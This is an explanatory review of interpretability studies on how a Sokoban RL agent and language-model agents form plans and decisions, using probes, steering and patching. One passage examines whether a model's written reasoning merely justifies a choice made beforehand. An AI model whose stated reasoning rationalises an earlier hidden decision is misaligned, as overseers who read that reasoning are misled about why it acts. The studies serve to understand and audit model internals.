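DRC had already behaved like a planner. It outperformed MuZero at Sokoban, and it solved more levels when researchers made it stand still for a few steps before its first move. But a large collection of rules of thumb might also benefit from extra computation, so Thomas Bush and colleagues examined the agent's memory directly in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

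### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of facts about individual squares. They gave each square two labels. The first is the side from which the agent will next enter the square, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never".

Suppose a box stands on row 3, column 3, its target is on row 5, column 5, and the agent is on row 1, column 3. The agent can move down three times, and the last two moves push the box to row 5. It then steps left and down to get behind the box, and pushes it right twice. The box label is "down" for rows 3 and 4 of column 3, "right" for columns 3 and 4 of row 5, and "never" for the other 60 squares. The agent enters seven squares, each labeled with the side it enters from, and the other 57 are labeled "never". Researchers can fill in these labels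 only after the episode ends, and the labels change as the agent moves along its route.

To predict the label of a square, a linear probe read the 32 numbers stored at that position. With five classes, this takes 160 parameters. A larger probe read the surrounding 3 × 3 patch, which takes 1,440. The baseline probes read the raw board at the same squares. All of them trained on 3,000 episodes and faced a test on 1,000 episodes from other levels. The table gives their macro F1 scores:

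| Label and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's entry, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's entry, 3 × 3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3 × 3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The baseline is easy to beat because one square of the board isn't enough to predict where a box will go, but it still helps show where the information is. Enlarging the patch doubled the baseline's score but only slightly raised the score of the probe on the network's memory, so the network has already gathered what it needs from across the board and stored the result at the relevant square. A probe that has 160 parameters and reads only one square is also unlikely to compute a route by itself.

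The decoded box routes contained fewer mistakes than the decoded agent routes, where most mistakes were in the walks between pushes. Bush and colleagues suspect that DRC plans the box routes first and then adds the walking.

### Plans that change before the agent moves

With a probe for every square, the researchers could draw the whole decoded plan as arrows on the board and watch it change from tick to tick. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have got behind it for the next push. Over the following ticks, the arrows for that route disappeared and were replaced by arrows for a longer route that worked. In other levels, the arrows extended forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often for several boxes at once.

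Such pictures are persuasive but hand-picked. To test more broadly, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 ticks before it could act. The F1 scores of the decoded plans rose over those ticks in all three layers, so the plans became better predictions of what the agent later did. One would expect this from a search, although a slower build-up of habits could also produce it.

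A set of levels designed around a corridor separates the two explanations better. Each level had a target at the mouth of the corridor with a box right beside it, and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target looks attractive but seals the corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three steps of standing still to solve that many. In the decoded plans, a path grew back from the far end of the corridor, and the agent gave up the bad push once that path reached the entrance. If the push were a habit triggered by the sight of the near box and target, the corridor's length should not matter.

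The researchers also changed levels while the agent was playing to test directly whether the plan responds to changed consequences. When a new wall blocked a planned box route, the plan changed to another route in all five examples they show. It responded less reliably when a wall vanished and opened a shortcut, using the shortcut in three of five examples. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching.

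### Sending the agent the long way round

To test control, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent always took the short route. They tried to make it take the long one by adding the probe's own weights to the memory. If $g_{x,y}$ is the vector of 32 numbers at square $(x,y)$ and $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for class $k$, the edit is

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

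The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. They made 25 levels of each kind and rotated and reflected them to make 200. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the desired direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent or the box had passed it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors from random, untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

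| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five random probes. Presumably some of them happened to discourage the agent from entering the short route, leaving only the long one. The most convincing result is therefore for box routes in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked. The result for box routes in layer 1 is much weaker.

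A follow-up experiment supports this reading. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction vectors, success fell much more for the agent's routes than for the boxes' routes. Much of the effect on the agent's route therefore came from blocking the short route rather than marking the long one, while the boxes' routes depended more on the direction vectors. Multiplying the vectors by too small a number changed nothing, and multiplying them by too large a number disrupted the network.

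Edits can also make the agent play better, which is hard to explain as damage. Bush and colleagues made 200 further levels with a corridor that the agent always blocked when it had no extra time to think. They then added information to the agent's memory that it would later step into the corridor, or that it would push the near box out of the way. At suitable strengths, these edits led the agent to solve levels it would otherwise have failed, much as extra time to think did. The first edit worked well in layer 2, while the second worked well in layer 3 but did no better than random vectors in layer 2. This suggests that the network detects conflicts between plans before it revises the box routes in layer 3.

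These results also meet the test of fulfilment, because when the researchers wrote a route into the memory, the box or the agent followed it to the end.

### Fifty-nine channels that hold paths

A probe mixes all 32 channels at a square, so it doesn't show which of them the network uses. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked at the channels one by one. Their network had the same three layers and three ticks as the one Bush and colleagues studied, but it was trained separately and for longer (2 billion steps instead of 250 million), and its input was coloured pictures of the board.

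Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the three layers. They found 20 that were active on squares from which a box would later move in a particular direction, and 10 that did the same for the agent. Another 29 combined several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Among the other 37 channels, 8 mostly mark targets, 4 hold the next move at the agent's square, and 4 spread that move across the whole board. The team could not interpret the remaining 21.

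Short-term path channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term path channels predict moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, the box label used by Bush and colleagues records only the first push. The network represents both, with the first push in a short-term channel and the second in a long-term channel. Once the first box has passed, the second push moves into a short-term channel.

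To test whether the network relies on these channels as memory, Taufeeque and colleagues set the channels' stored values to zero at each step. The network could then refill a channel only from the latest picture and the other channels. Zeroing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Some of that gap could reflect the larger number of path channels, so the team also zeroed random sets of 37 path channels. The solve rate still fell by 41.3%, about four times as much as for the non-path channels.

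### How the weights build a path

Because each path channel has a plain meaning, Taufeeque and colleagues could interpret the weights that connect one channel to another. These weights form 3 × 3 grids called kernels, which set how much each square receives from itself and its eight neighbours.

In a row with a box in column 2 and a target in column 6, the box has to be pushed right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The encoder starts the path at both ends by activating the "box right" channel in column 2, where the box is, and column 5, next to the target. A forward kernel then copies activation one square to the right, from column 2 to 3, because a box pushed right from column 2 will be in column 3. A backward kernel copies activation one square to the left, from column 5 to 4, because a box pushed right into column 5 must have come from column 4. The two segments meet to form a complete route.

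Other kernels make a path turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight. Several layers extend the path one after another, so it can grow by more than one square per move. In a 20 × 20 level, paths reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

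On their own, these kernels would extend the path past the target or into a wall. The encoder and the channels that mark targets prevent this by adding negative values there. The kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones, which also removes paths that lead to dead ends. In one level, a path growing back from the target ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back along the path and weakened it until a different branch could replace it at an earlier junction. When the team forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network's plan went through the wall.

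They repeated this test on 512 levels, choosing moments when a square of the plan lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels also serve other purposes, which may explain the lower figure.

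One of those jobs is choosing between routes. If two short-term channels encode different directions for the same box on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a level in which going down then right and going right then down were equally good. Both routes were active at first, but within two steps one had suppressed the other. When the team cut the kernels between the two directions, both routes remained active. A tie like this helps distinguish a plan from the values behind it, because equal values can't determine which route the network chooses. In this case, the network breaks the tie through the kernels between the two directions.

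The path activations resemble action values, because targets feed positive numbers into them and obstacles feed negative ones, but they don't measure the agent's expected return. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so a longer route is worth less. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the other two, it chose the shorter one. In this level, the network chose whichever path connected with the target first and most strongly. The agent normally takes short routes because they take fewer ticks to complete, not because the network stores a higher value for them.

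The kernels also hold part of a world model. The weights that extend the "box right" channels encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one column to the right, while the activations in those channels hold the plan. Editing the activations therefore changes what the agent is going to do, whereas editing the kernels changes the effects the network predicts for its actions.

### Scaling the kernels

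On this account, the network fails on large boards because its paths fade after 10 to 15 squares. It trained only on 10 × 10 levels, counting the outer walls. As a simplified example, if each extension passed on 90% of the activation, 35% would be left after 10 squares and 4% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the proportion passed on to 108%, so the path would no longer fade, and the functions that squash each activation would stop it from growing without limit.

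Taufeeque and colleagues scaled up the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state, and the agent then solved a 40 × 40 level that the original network had failed. Their main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but their appendix gives 1.2 and shows a 40 × 40 run at 1.4 in which the plan got stuck in a loop. Too large a factor may do harm by strengthening faint, wrong paths as well, as would happen in the toy version at 126% per square. With a factor of 1.2, the network also solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 before.

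The part of the network that picks the move accepts only boards of the original size, so for these tests the team replaced it with a 135-parameter probe, which had matched the original on 77.9% of moves. The experiment therefore shows that the recurrent layers can build long plans, but not that the complete original agent can play on large boards.

### The stored plan and the committed move

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network turns a finished route on the board into the agent's next move in four stages. First, the agent-movement channels copy the box routes, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box it pushes, and add the walks in between. Second, four channels called grid next action pick out the move at the agent's current square. Third, four channels called pooled next action spread that move over the whole board. Finally, a small network reads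 the pooled channels and outputs the move. After the agent moves, the new image of the board erases the completed step from the plan.

The team tested each group of channels on 10,000 moves. Each group's score is the share of moves where editing its channels made the agent take a targeted alternative instead of the move it would have made.

| What they edited | Score |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action | 99.7% |
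| Grid next action | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Box movement, found with a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, found with a probe | 20.7% |

The pooled next-action channels rank highest in the table, but this is weak evidence that they encode the agent's decision, because they come immediately before the output, where almost any correct edit will work. They are also among the 37 channels whose stored values the network could lose with little effect. It can refill them from the path channels at every step, but it can't easily replace a lost plan. The two experiments rank the channels in opposite orders because one measures control over the next move and the other measures which information the network needs to keep from one step to the next.

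The score also penalises edits to later parts of a plan. In the earlier example, suppose a researcher changes the planned push on row 5, column 3 from "right" to "left". The agent's next three moves are still down, but the fourth changes from left to right because the agent now has to get to the other side of the box. A test of the next move would record three failures, even though the edit sends the box in the opposite direction. Similarly, the score of 53.2% understates the role of the agent-movement channels, because they determine the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box and the team also counted moves when it was.

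The stored plan and the committed move would both pass the four tests for a decision variable. Each predicts what the agent does, controls it, changes when the board changes, and, when edited, leads the agent to act on the edited version. The committed move covers one step and then disappears, while the stored plan covers dozens of steps and determines the committed moves within them. An engineer can stop the agent's next push by editing the pooled channels, but sending a box to another target requires editing the path channels or overriding every move along the way.

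Taufeeque and colleagues go too far in concluding from their table that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one. Their reason is that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. For box movement, channels and probe differ by only about four points, and each figure has an uncertainty of more than two. The probe does much worse for agent movement, but in the other network, edits with probe vectors redirected the agent's entire route in over 90% of levels. Those edits covered many squares and lasted for many steps, which may make up for a less exact direction.

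### What made this case tractable

Several features of Sokoban and DRC made the plan unusually easy to find. DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for a fact about a given square. The game is deterministic and fully visible, and a route is naturally described as a set of arrows, so they could guess the right concepts before they trained a probe. One team could also inspect all 96 channels by eye, which nobody could do for the tens of thousands of activations in a layer of a larger network.

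However, neither the two labels nor the path channels specify the order in which the agent will move the boxes, so the decoded plan is closer to a map of routes than to a complete sequence of actions. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides to stop partway through pushing one box, push another and return to the first. They also found that moving the agent or an obstacle slightly could change which plan the network chose, for no apparent reason.

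There is less evidence beyond this one design. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in versions of DRC with other numbers of layers and ticks, and in a Sokoban agent built on ResNet, a standard architecture for image recognition. They also probed a DRC agent in another game, Mini PacMan, but call those results preliminary. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

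Taufeeque and colleagues checked four more networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. They automatically labelled a channel if it predicted moves in one direction well enough, and found between 28 and 36 box- and agent-movement channels in each network. All four networks had both short- and long-term channels and similar kernels for extending paths, and most had the mutual suppression between directions. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones in the first network, with an F1 of 73.7%. These results show that training tends to produce the same structure, but the researchers didn't repeat the full set of interventions in each network.

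In the most recent work on this case, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI agents could rediscover the findings of Bush and colleagues. They gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether the Sokoban agent forms internal plans and how those plans guide its behaviour. The teams worked in a simulated research community called Station, without access to the web or to the original findings. Du and Chung had divided those findings into 11 parts, of which Station recovered an average of 8.33 (75.8%) over three runs. Other automated research systems with comparable experiment time recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%.

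This is weaker than an independent replication. Chung is an author of both papers, and the marking scheme gives credit for using the same methods as the original, such as levels with a short and a long route, so a team that confirmed the plan in a different way would have lost points. The underlying language models are also newer than the original paper, which may have been in their training data. However, the other systems used some of the same models and scored low, which suggests that recall alone wouldn't have been enough.

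The AI agents were better at finding probes than at using them for interventions or to explain how plans form. Station missed that the network searches from both the boxes and the targets, which Bush and colleagues had inferred from pictures of decoded plans and Taufeeque and colleagues later found in the weights. Du and Chung attribute the other systems' failures largely to unsuitable probing targets chosen early on, which undermined later experiments. These results don't show how to choose the right probing targets when the environment has no board.

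## Decisions in language-model agents

A language model's memory is not laid out like a board, so researchers cannot use its layout to decide where to look. When the model acts as an agent, it receives a written description of its situation, called the prompt, and writes a reply that a program carries out. In the corridor example, the prompt might be "You are on square 6 and the door is shut. Reply FORWARD, BACK or WAIT."

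The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Like Leela, it is a transformer, but it keeps a vector for each token instead of each square of a board. The vector at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token. The model adds a token to the text and repeats the process, and attention gives each new position access to information from all the earlier ones.

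A language-model agent's action may take many tokens, and there may be no fixed list of actions, since a search query can be any text. The world model is implicit, and the prompt may state much of what it contains, so a probe can find the square and the door simply because the prompt mentions them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so the choice might form at the end of the prompt, during the reasoning, or only when the model writes the action. An early leaning can affect the action directly, through attention, or indirectly, by changing the written reasoning, which then affects the action.

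### Values that the agent doesn't act on

In *Represented but Not Used*, Yuzhang Luo and colleagues tested whether agents make bad choices even after judging the consequences correctly. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, whose names include their size in billions of weights.

In the first environment, Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every cell it has seen. The smallest model reached the goal on 12.6% of maps and the other two on 55% and 58%. The agents often moved in loops, which occurred in 81% of the smallest model's runs. The other environment, WebShop, is a simulated online shop where the agent searches and clicks to buy a product that matches an instruction. The agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how well the purchase matches.

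In Grid, the value of a move is

$$V(s,a) = -d(s_a, g),$$

where $s_a$ is the cell the move leads to, $g$ is the goal and $d$ is the length of the shortest path on the map as the agent knows it, counting unseen cells as free. WebShop has no such formula. There, Luo and colleagues had the model finish the task 40 times after each candidate click and took the average reward as the click's value.

They then trained linear probes on activations taken before the model wrote anything. The Grid probe uses the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict the values of all four moves. The WebShop probe compares the activations at two products' names in the list of allowed clicks and predicts which click is worth more. The table shows how often the probe and the model each picked the better action.

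| Environment and model | Probe right, model wrong | Probe wrong, model right | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 39.6% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 62.2% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 64.0% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 43.9% | 8.3% | 40.4% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS 20B | 39.8% | 12.7% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 39.8% | 9.5% | 40.4% | 10.3% |

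Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. A similar gap appears in the chess puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong, but here the right answer comes from a trained probe rather than from the network's own output layer, as it did for Leela.

The WebShop figures are less striking than they look. The probe was right in 80 to 84% of states and the model in about half. If their errors were independent, the probe would be right and the model wrong in 37 to 43% of states, which is close to the observed range. The model was right about half the time partly because the design compared clicks that the model itself often chose in repeated samples.

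In Grid, some of the model's errors are debatable. According to the prompt, an unknown cell is neither free nor blocked, but the value is computed as if it were free, so an agent that took a longer route through cells it knew to be free would count as wrong. Such caution doesn't explain the loops, though. GPT-OSS also writes some reasoning before it acts, so its mistakes may arise after the point where the probe reads the values. The two Qwen models have no separate reasoning stage.

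### Does the probe work out the values itself?

Linear probes recovered the whole 25-cell map without error in 72 to 80% of states, which is unsurprising because the prompt lists the cells. The value probe might therefore be calculating values from a map that the network holds for other purposes.

Luo and colleagues' main argument against this is that the probe also succeeds when the agent has to take a detour. Suppose the goal is three cells above the agent and an obstacle blocks the cell directly above the agent. Moving left, right or down leaves the agent four cells from the goal, counting only rows and columns. But after moving down, it needs six steps because it still has to get round the obstacle. The probe ranks such moves correctly much more often than the simple count does.

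The simple count is a weak baseline because it ignores obstacles. A linear probe couldn't compute paths from the 25 cell labels alone, since the obstacles that matter depend on where the agent and the goal are. But the prompt also states which neighbouring cells are blocked, and "blocked above, goal above" already suggests that moving down is a bad idea. Another linear probe predicted the distance to the goal from every cell on the map, including cells far from the agent where obstacles force a detour. That result is harder to explain by the information about neighbouring cells in the prompt.

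A better baseline would be a probe trained on the facts in the prompt: the agent's position, the goal, the map and the blocked neighbours. Another control would be to train the probe on the activations to predict distances to a place the agent has no reason to care about, such as the mirror image of the goal. If it predicted these equally well, the probe would be doing the calculation. Without these controls, the experiment shows that the values are easy to read from the activations, but not that the network had evaluated the moves.

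The same doubt applies in WebShop, where ranking products by how many words they share with the instruction was a strong baseline. The probe was also trained on feedback from thousands of simulated purchases, and the model never received that feedback.

### Why pushing along the probe did little

Next, Luo and colleagues tried to make the models act on the decoded values. They added the smallest change to the activations that would make the probe read a higher value for the better action. The models' preferences hardly changed. Larger changes in the same direction helped in some layers, but not consistently.

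A direction that is good for reading a quantity can be bad for changing it. Suppose one activation holds the value plus some noise, and another holds only the noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first. Now suppose that a later layer adds the two:

| Change | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Probe reads | Later layer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value really rises by 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
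| Edit along the probe | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | 0 |

The edit convinces the probe completely and has no effect on the later layer.

Luo and colleagues' alternative, Natural Value Transport (NVT), imitates the first row. It learns how activations change when values change naturally. In Grid, they used pairs of prompts that differ in a single cell, which one prompt lists as free and the other as an obstacle. In WebShop, they compared two products on the same page. If $\Delta v_i$ is the difference in value for pair $i$ and $\Delta h_i$ is the difference in activations, NVT fits a matrix

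$$B = \arg\min_B \sum_i w_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2,$$

where $w_i$ weights the pairs and the last term keeps $B$ small. To change the values by $\delta v$, one adds $B\,\delta v$ to the activations. For the example above, this gives the edit (1, 0), which reaches the later layer in full.

NVT shifted the models' preferences towards the better action more consistently than the probe did, mainly in later layers. Neither random directions of the same length nor a scrambled version of NVT reproduced the pattern. Luo and colleagues then used the probe to pick an action and NVT to push the model towards it at each step.

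| Environment and model | Outcome without steering | Outcome with steering | Choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 14% success | 30% success | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS 20B | 58% success | 64% success | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 59% success | 68% success | 37.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 0.473 reward | 0.501 reward | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.417 reward | 0.458 reward | 16.5% |
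| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 0.358 reward | 0.452 reward | 55.1% |

The Grid figures come from 100 maps, so GPT-OSS's six extra successes could be due to chance, but Qwen 7B's sixteen probably aren't. In Grid, the program also replaced illegal moves with the highest-scoring legal move before the agent acted, and the reported results don't separate the effect of these replacements from the effect of steering.

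It's also unclear what NVT edits. In Grid, it learns from prompts that report an extra obstacle, so it may push the model away from a move by making the model represent an obstacle there. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal representations of their paired prompts may differ in more than value. If so, NVT resembles moving the imaginary cheese in the maze, where the edit changed the mouse's choice by changing its beliefs.

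### Tools that a model needs and doesn't call

Many language-model agents can call tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, by writing a request in a set format. The choice between calling a tool and answering directly gives researchers a simple decision to study.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models call tools when they need them. They had four models answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model if that model failed at least once. By that standard, the models either used an unnecessary tool or failed to use a necessary one on 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to use it when necessary on 39.0%.

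Cheng and colleagues found that linear probes could often decode both whether a tool was necessary and whether the model would call one, though necessity was harder to decode for factual questions. In late layers, at the end of the prompt, the two probe directions were almost perpendicular. When the researchers traced individual questions, they found that in most errors the probe had correctly classified whether a tool was needed, but the model then acted otherwise. They conclude that models often recognise their limits but don't act accordingly.

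The perpendicular directions are weak evidence for this. In the two-activation example, the probe subtracts the activations and the later layer adds them, so their directions are perpendicular even though the value drives what the later layer receives. The tracing result depends on treating the probe's output as the model's own assessment. A probe that had learned that long multiplications are hard would classify the need correctly even if the model had not assessed itself.

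### Choices made before the reasoning

If a model decides before it writes its reasoning, the reasoning may justify the decision instead of helping to make it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkivel Esakkiraja and colleagues examined this possibility in two models that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the reasoning began, their probes ranked a random case in which the model later called a tool above a random case in which it did not more than 90% of the time.

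The probes' accuracy fell about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered to almost perfect by the end. Their predictions before and after the reasoning agreed in over 80% of cases. But some prompts come with no tools, or with tools that don't fit the request, so a probe that detects whether a suitable tool is available would predict most calls, whether or not the model had already decided.

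Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore steered the models along the difference between the average activations before "call" and before "no call". In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model responded that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning ended up justifying a call that set the volume to 100. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed a decision.

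This shows that the direction influences the decision, but not that the decision exists before the reasoning, because the researchers computed the direction at the end of the prompt but also applied it throughout the reasoning. Qwen3-4B can also run without reasoning, which allows a comparison. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed its decision on two benchmarks, with 100 cases for steering each way.

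| Benchmark and change | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, call to no call | 49% | 18% |
| When2Call, no call to call | 62% | 29% |
| BFCL, call to no call | 26% | 20% |
| BFCL, no call to call | 53% | 27% |

Steering worked better with reasoning than without it in every row, and often more than twice as well. If the choice were complete before the reasoning began, removing the reasoning should make little difference. Part of steering's effect therefore seems to build up as the model writes and rereads its own text. Steering only at the end of the prompt would show how much of the choice is made before the reasoning begins.

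The decision is easier to locate when the model replies at once. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ only in one verb, which makes the prompt a request either to carry something out or to analyze it. The verb determines whether Qwen3-8B's reply opens with a tool call or with ordinary text. Activation patching traced the difference to the last position of the prompt, where a single direction controls whether the model makes a call. Because the prompts are otherwise identical, the result can't come from one prompt offering a better tool. However, the direction might represent what the user asked for rather than the decision that follows from it.

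Models also choose between tools before they write a tool's name. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) averages the activations from two example requests to get a vector for each tool, then steers by adding the difference between two tools' vectors. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool for 56 to 78% of held-out tool pairs. Near the output, such steering could work just by raising the score of the tool's name, but a comparison with the directions that raise those scores indicated that the models make part of the choice earlier.

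### A map, a plan and some reasoning in between

Choosing a move in a maze takes more working out than choosing most tool calls, so the reasoning may matter more. Raghu Arghal and colleagues studied this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a complete text map of a grid, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 in size, and asked for one move at a time.

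A probe with a hidden layer identified the contents of about 70 to 75% of cells from activations at the end of the prompt, while a linear probe identified 39% on 11 × 11 grids. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were each off by less than two squares on average. The hidden-layer probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the reasoning.

Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to check whether the agent's wrong moves made sense given what it seemed to believe. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the real map explained the agent's moves better overall, since 87% of them were correct on the real map and 82.5% on the decoded one. In an open grid, two of the four directions are often correct, so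 a small shift in the goal's position can easily turn a wrong move into a right one. Testing the moves on maps with random errors of the same size would show how much of the 58% is due to chance.

They also trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after. However, it got all of the first five moves right more often before the reasoning (7.3% of the time) than after. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but agents often walk in straight lines, so a decoder that detected only the goal's general direction would also beat random guessing.

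The decoder missed a third of first moves after the reasoning, even though the model had normally settled on one by then. This is probably because the reasoning text already contains the choice. The model can attend to that text when it writes the move, so the activations in between don't need to encode the choice.

The patching results fit this explanation. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7 × 7 grids by moving the agent or the goal so that no move was best in both. They then copied activations between runs at four places: the whole grid description, the changed cells, the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning. In 456 runs where they patched one of three layers, the action never changed. Patching all layers always changed it. In a control where the same move was best in both grids, the patches never changed the action in 144 runs.

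Replacing every layer's activations for the grid description with those from another grid in effect gives the model a different prompt, so the success of all-layer patching there reveals little about where the decision is. Its failures are more informative. According to the main text, all-layer patching worked only on the grid description and on the token just before the action, although the appendix mentions no such exception. If the main text is right, replacing everything at the end of the prompt didn't change the move, even though the decoder had recovered traces of a plan there. This may be because the model could still read the original grid while it reasoned. Single-layer patches may also have failed because other layers held the same information.

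### Planning a word ahead

A language model may need to plan even when its only task is to write text. To write "an" before "accountant", it has to settle on the noun first, or at least on how it begins. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use such cases in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* to define planning inside a language model. Under their definition, a representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to write words that lead up to it (backward planning). A model that represents "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas" would plan forwards but not backwards, since the next word would be "is" anyway.

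Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest always continued with "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it belonged. To see why, they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward step's output from its input. They found features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", that were active before the article.

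Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to write "an", and multiplying them by five made correct answers more likely in cases the models had got wrong. Neither edit had much effect on "a", the more common article. To test whether the noun's features raised the score of "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits with all other features frozen. The effect was much weaker, which indicates that the noun acts largely through intermediate features that select the article. The models also chose "is" in "there is 1 dog left", a phrase they are less likely to have memorised as a single unit than "an accountant".

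Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for a line's rhyme sound and strengthened those for a different one. The 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model then ended the next line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its ordinary rhymes. However, the words it wrote before the new rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words did. The models therefore chose a rhyme in advance (forward planning) but hardly adjusted the earlier words to suit it (backward planning). Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found both kinds of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a feature for "rabbit" shaped the whole line leading up to the word. Planning improved with size in the Qwen3 models, but this trend comes from one family of models with at most 14 billion weights, so it is a poor basis for predictions about much larger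 models.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui asked where in the text such a plan sits. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", the model could store the rhyme at the line break before it starts the second line, or it could write most of the second line and then look back at "fright". In large models of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, their linear probes could predict the rhyming word from the line break, much better than from the first word of the next line. In ordinary text, the probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies.

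They then copied activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The table shows how often the second line took on the new rhyme when they patched all layers.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, although the rhyme was readable there in all three models. In Gemma, patching single layers showed the influence moving from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Patching at the break produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of lines. That estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates from 40% to 90% across pairs, but steering with many more prompts gave the same pattern.

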